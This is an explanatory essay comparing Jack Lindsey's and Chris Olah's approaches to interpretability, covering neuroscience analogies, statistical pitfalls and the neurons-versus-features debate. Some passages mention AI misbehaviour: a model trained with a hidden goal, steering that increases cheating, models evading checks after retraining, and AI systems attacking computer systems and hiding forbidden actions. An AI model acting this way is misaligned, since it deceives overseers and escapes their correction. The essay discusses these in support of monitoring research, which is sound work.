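Starting from a human concept is reasonable when the concern is already specific, such as whether a model detects that it is being tested. But this approach also makes it easier for researchers to find what they expect, so controls matter more.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscience methods on a system they already understood, a simulation of the chip in an early Atari games console. Like Lindsey with Claude, they could record and change any part of it. They treated three games, including *Donkey Kong*, as the chip's "behaviours".

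They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn. In 1,560 cases none of the games would start, and in 186 cases exactly one game failed. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which different games use differently, but a researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might conclude that it contained *Donkey Kong* transistors. The activity of some transistors also closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though they didn't directly set it. The methods revealed plenty of structure but explained very little about how the chip works.

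Suppressing a feature and watching a behaviour change, as in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, carries the same risk. Swaps are more informative than disabling a part because they test what information the part carries, not only whether the behaviour depends on it. When "Texas" is replaced with "California", the answer "Sacramento" would be hard to get by breaking something at random. Jonas and Kording also wrote that their results would have meant more if they could have isolated one computation at a time. Researchers can do this fairly well with a language model by choosing a short prompt.

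But Jonas and Kording could see how much their methods had missed only because engineers already knew how the chip worked. Nobody knows how Claude works in that way. A few successful swaps can confirm part of an explanation while the overall organisation remains unknown. Jonas and Kording propose trying methods first on systems whose workings are known. The model deliberately trained to have a hidden goal was a partial test of this kind, since the researchers knew the goal but not the mechanism.

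### A dead salmon in a scanner

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent activity related to the people's emotions. They had tested many points in the scan without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 tests and a 5% chance of a false positive in each, about 500 points will look significant even when there is no real activity.

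*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and mentions the biology comparison by Lindsey and colleagues as one of several analogies with more mature sciences. In one experiment, a language model with random connection strengths processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Simple classifiers could partly predict from its activations whether a review was positive, although the model had learned nothing. The paper also cites work in which tools for extracting features, and even methods based on interventions, produced plausible explanations of random networks.

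The obvious safeguard is to run the same analysis on a randomised network and see whether the result is weaker. Partly trained networks are also useful for comparison. The introspection work includes a similar comparison, since the models could not distinguish injections from ordinary trials before they were trained as assistants. In the Dallas example, a random network has not learned any state capitals, so a swap would have no correct answer to redirect.

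Such comparisons do not solve what the paper describes as the deeper problem, that several incompatible explanations can fit the same results equally well. In the dispute over introspection, for example, either a detector of internal tampering or a general detector of oddness could explain the results of Lindsey's original trials. More trials of the same kind would never have separated the two explanations, so a new condition was needed in which they predicted different results.

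### Human words for machine states

Critics also object to words such as "introspective", "desperate" and "thought". A commenter on the forum LessWrong complained that Lindsey's introspection paper misleads readers by wrongly equating awareness with detecting a signal. Singh and colleagues make the point more carefully. They accept that researchers like Lindsey define their terms by what a system does, but argue that passing tests based on those definitions does not justify the stronger meaning that readers will attach to the words.

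Lindsey's defence starts from how models learn. Representing anger helps a model predict what an angry person will write. Developers then train the model to play an assistant whose character also comes largely from human examples, so the model can use the same representations to decide what the assistant does. This is a good reason to expect patterns for emotions that affect behaviour, but not to think that anyone feels the emotions. On Lindsey's own picture, the model is closer to a novelist than to a character, and a novelist can keep track of a character's despair without sharing it.

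He is sometimes careful about this. For example, when Claude described an injected thought as overly intense, he warned that Claude might have made up that detail, since the experiment could verify only that it had noticed something and named the concept. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary from a Stanford neuroscience group, calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains, but sees value in developing methods to analyse them.

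The causal results don't depend on the human names for the patterns. If researchers called the desperation pattern "pattern 17", strengthening it would still increase cheating. The names matter when someone uses them to predict something new, as Lindsey does with guilt. Anthropic monitors patterns for guilt and shame during training because they can reveal that the model has done something it represents as wrong. Lindsey advises against strengthening these patterns to improve the model's behaviour, because people shamed for every mistake develop other problems and a model that emulates people might too. Researchers could test that prediction by training two copies of a model, one with stronger guilt patterns, and comparing their behaviour in unrelated situations.

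## How Lindsey's framing compares with Chris Olah's

Chris Olah was comparing neural networks with living things well before Lindsey entered the field. Olah led the interpretability team at OpenAI until December 2020 and then helped found Anthropic. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes him as one of the first to try systematically to open the black box and "understand all its pieces".

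Olah's and Lindsey's framings overlap a great deal. Olah co-authored the 2025 biology paper, so its comparison with organisms is partly his, and he used the microscope metaphor before Lindsey did. The differences described below are mostly inferred from what each man has written and chosen to study, rather than stated by either of them.

### Olah's microscope

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, start from the history of the microscope. Once biologists could see cells, they began to ask different questions about living things, and the paper suggests that a close look at neurons and their connections could do the same for neural networks. It makes three claims, modelled on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839:

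1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. Each corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the simplest case.
2. Connections link features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. Olah calls this universality.

Schwann's third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues mention this error because they think stating a bold claim clearly is useful even if it later fails.

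Their examples came mostly from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. In one circuit, neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels feed into a neuron for cars. The connection strengths show that the car neuron responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. A claim like this is easy to test, since changing the connections should change what the neuron responds to. The paper proposes investigating a network empirically, perhaps like an organism, and requiring claims about it to be falsifiable.

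Olah also made the argument about access that drew Lindsey away from animal brains. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), he admits to knowing little about neuroscience but lists reasons why his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. He can record every neuron and knows the strength of every connection, whereas a neuroscientist with a complete wiring diagram of a brain would still not know the connection strengths. Later that year, in the rough note *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, he called comparisons with biology underrated relative to those with physics, which often encourage researchers to zoom out.

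In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah imagined an alien organism with the abilities of neural networks landing on Earth and biologists fighting for the right to study it. He then imagined people rushing to reverse-engineer a program with the same abilities that they had found on the internet. He developed this second comparison in an informal note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, which compares a network's connection strengths to a compiled program and its architecture to the machine that runs it.

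Comparing interpretability to reverse engineering a program creates different expectations than comparing it to biology. Someone who reverse-engineers a program can hope to recover all of it, because a programmer once wrote it in readable form, but a biologist can't hope to understand a mouse that completely. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath placed the study of mechanisms closer to natural science than to engineering or computer science, while Olah has been comfortable with both comparisons. This difference is one of emphasis, and it is inferred.

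### Neurons or features

Olah and Lindsey do not clearly disagree about the basic unit of study. Both 2025 papers use features, and Olah's first claim in 2020 was also about features. But in 2020 he and his colleagues found most of their features by examining individual neurons. The move away from neurons came later, and some researchers now think it was a mistake.

One reason for the move was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this observation from superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. Olah and Cammarata had also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this as a sign that the network was storing the car feature in those neurons for later neurons to recover.

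Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which Olah co-authored, used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a small one-layer model. The median neuron scored 0 on the paper's interpretability scale, which ran to 14. In a July 2024 Anthropic update, Olah recalled that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the field's most important open problem.

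Cammarata now disputes his and Olah's joint reading of the car circuit. If the network were storing cars among the dog neurons, something later in the network would have to read that combination, and Cammarata says nothing does. He also knows of no second published circuit with the required structure. He then trained versions of InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the improved version.

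Cammarata's most telling result is that, across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller networks used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. Superposition predicts that a network short of neurons will instead pack unrelated concepts together. In language models, he attributes most of the remaining confusion to neurons that gradually come to respond to related things. One began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to unrelated things.

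The image results are strong evidence about image classifiers, but a language model has far more concepts to represent. The main measurements for language models come from Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper with Cammarata as a co-author. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons, and another model used these to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. That test was fairly easy because it compared passages that activate the neuron with random text. In a harder test, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron.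 Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

The Anthropic work by Shone and Dunlap addresses two further reasons for abandoning neurons. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, although representations had seemed to change from layer to layer. Facts had also seemed to be spread over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong does usually require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

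In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons for safety work on open models. Steering behaviour with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Using neurons to detect harmful text worked better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The sceptics' best numbers come from a new group, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and asked how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs grew about twentyfold:

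36 × (21.5 / 37.9) ≈ 20

That raised it from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. They also found that the model Tigges and colleagues used looks less sparse, keeping about 18% of its active neurons, when the count includes a group of neurons that the original test left untouched.

These results do not contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai have yet to test. But they challenge the idea that a network of such neurons would be easy to read as a whole, because an exact account of it would still involve a great many neurons. The replacement model in the 2025 papers needs only about a hundred features at each token position, but it reproduces the original model less accurately, so the shorter account it gives may be wrong.

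Linsefors (2026) takes an intermediate position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, arguing that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output) but not in the neurons. The reasoning is that the residual stream has more need for compression, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons, but researchers would still need other units for the residual stream. Much of Lindsey's recent work, including the injected thoughts and emotion steering, acts on the residual stream, so a return to neurons would affect it less than it would affect attribution graphs.

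Cammarata's views also don't count against studying networks as biologists would. He writes of neurons growing and sprouting offshoots. He objects to the 2025 microscope's use of a trained copy of the network, and wants researchers to look at the network itself.

### What the cell would be

Lindsey and colleagues compared features with cells but warned that features are poorly defined. Neurons would suit the comparison better in one respect, because two people counting the neurons in a network will get the same number, though they might disagree about how many different jobs the neurons do. Cammarata says his estimate of 90% depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one regards as "one thing".

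Biologists face a similar problem. They can count the cells in a piece of tissue more easily than they can decide how many types of cell it contains, because the number of types depends on how finely they sort the cells. If neurons are the cells of a network, features are more like cell types. The number of features could then vary with the researcher's tool, and features could still be useful, as cell types are to biologists.

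The match with neurons also has flaws. Engineers fix the number of neurons before training, whereas an organism grows its cells. The neurons in this dispute also exist only in the MLP layers. Attention layers have no equivalent, so a full account of a language model would need at least one other kind of part.

### Small circuits and whole traits

Lindsey and Olah differ most clearly in the level at which they work. In the 2021 interview, Olah said he prefers small circuits because neural networks are very easy to misunderstand, and researchers can be objectively right about a small enough piece. He and his colleagues understood some pieces so well that they could write the connection strengths by hand. He called this an "epistemic foundation" for everything else.

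The drawback is scale, since the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood at that time had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Olah hoped to find larger structures, which he compared to tissues, and to use circuits as the basis for understanding them.

Lindsey's team often starts with high-level phenomena, such as introspection, emotions or a model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines how a whole class of representations differs from the rest of the model's processing, without first working out the circuits underneath. Olah has stated his reasons for starting small, but the claim that Lindsey reverses the order is an inference from Lindsey's research. Olah may not object to the reversal. One attendee's account of Olah's keynote to computational neuroscientists,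 *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, has a section headed "Psychology of the machine".

The dispute over introspection illustrates Olah's worry. Knowing the circuit in detail might have settled whether the models detect tampering or just anything odd. But researchers did not need a circuit to show that strengthening "desperation" makes a model cheat more often. Starting at the top seems reasonable for predicting or changing behaviour, but is riskier for claims about what kind of process produces it.

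### Whether the same parts form everywhere

Universality was one of Olah's three founding claims, and he was still enthusiastic about it in 2021. He told 80,000 Hours that networks with different architectures and training data had developed the same features, and even the same connections between them, which he compared to animals having similar anatomies. Some features also matched findings in brains. CLIP, an OpenAI model that pairs images with captions, had a neuron that responded to pictures of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name. Neuroscientists had earlier found human neurons that respond similarly to Halle Berry and Jennifer Aniston.

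How much work researchers can reuse from one model to the next depends on whether universality holds. *Zoom In* describes a possible "periodic table" of visual features that they could use across models. If universality is largely false, they will have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing so quickly.

The biology paper depends less on different models sharing mechanisms, because an existence proof is worth having even if only one model has the mechanism. The two men's framings seem to differ here, but Olah helped write both papers, so the difference could simply reflect the papers' different purposes.

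The evidence from language models is mixed. Gemma-2-2B gets from Dallas to Austin through the intermediate step of Texas, as Claude does. But only a few of the other models researchers have tested seem to plan a rhyme at the newline. Perhaps universality holds better for simple recall than for strategies a model can do without, though two examples are far too few to establish that.

Lindsey's workspace study also makes a different kind of general claim, that Claude and the brain both make a small amount of information available for many uses. The two need not have the same parts for this to be true, just as octopus and human eyes both form images although they evolved separately and are built differently. This kind of universality could hold even if no circuit in one model matched a circuit in another.

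### What would count as success

In the 2021 interview, Olah described several levels of success. At the highest, researchers would understand everything in a powerful AI system and could be confident that nothing in it was unsafe. They might even use the model as an instrument for learning about the world, which he called "microscope AI". At the next level, they would fully understand one slice of the model, such as whether it was being manipulative at that moment. Below that, they would catch some problems with some probability, which would at least give developers a second chance.

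Being able to start again when a check finds a problem can help developers a lot. With the same invented 10% risk as in the earlier example, a check that caught half of the dangerous models instead of a quarter would cut the risk for a model that passed to about 5.3%. The benefit would be smaller if retraining taught the model to evade the check without fixing the problem.

In the 3 December 2026 update, Lindsey explained why full understanding is no longer the main focus of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while also studying model cognition at several levels of abstraction.

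Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Developers have long checked models by reading their answers and written reasoning, but models increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. He therefore wants to develop monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

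AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's team has put considerable work into helping investigators learn what the models were "thinking" in these incidents. The team also studies how the effects of training generalise, because efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These plans resemble the lower grades on Olah's scale and bring the team closer to Nanda's pragmatic position. They don't necessarily mean that Lindsey and Olah now disagree about the top grade. Olah already treated partial success as valuable in 2021, and the reasons above would apply even if full understanding were achievable in the long run. Cammarata thinks the prospects for full understanding are much better than most researchers believe. If he is right, neurons could also help with the nearer-term work. Shone and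 Dunlap report an early example in which comparing a model's neurons before and after further training helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the training had introduced.
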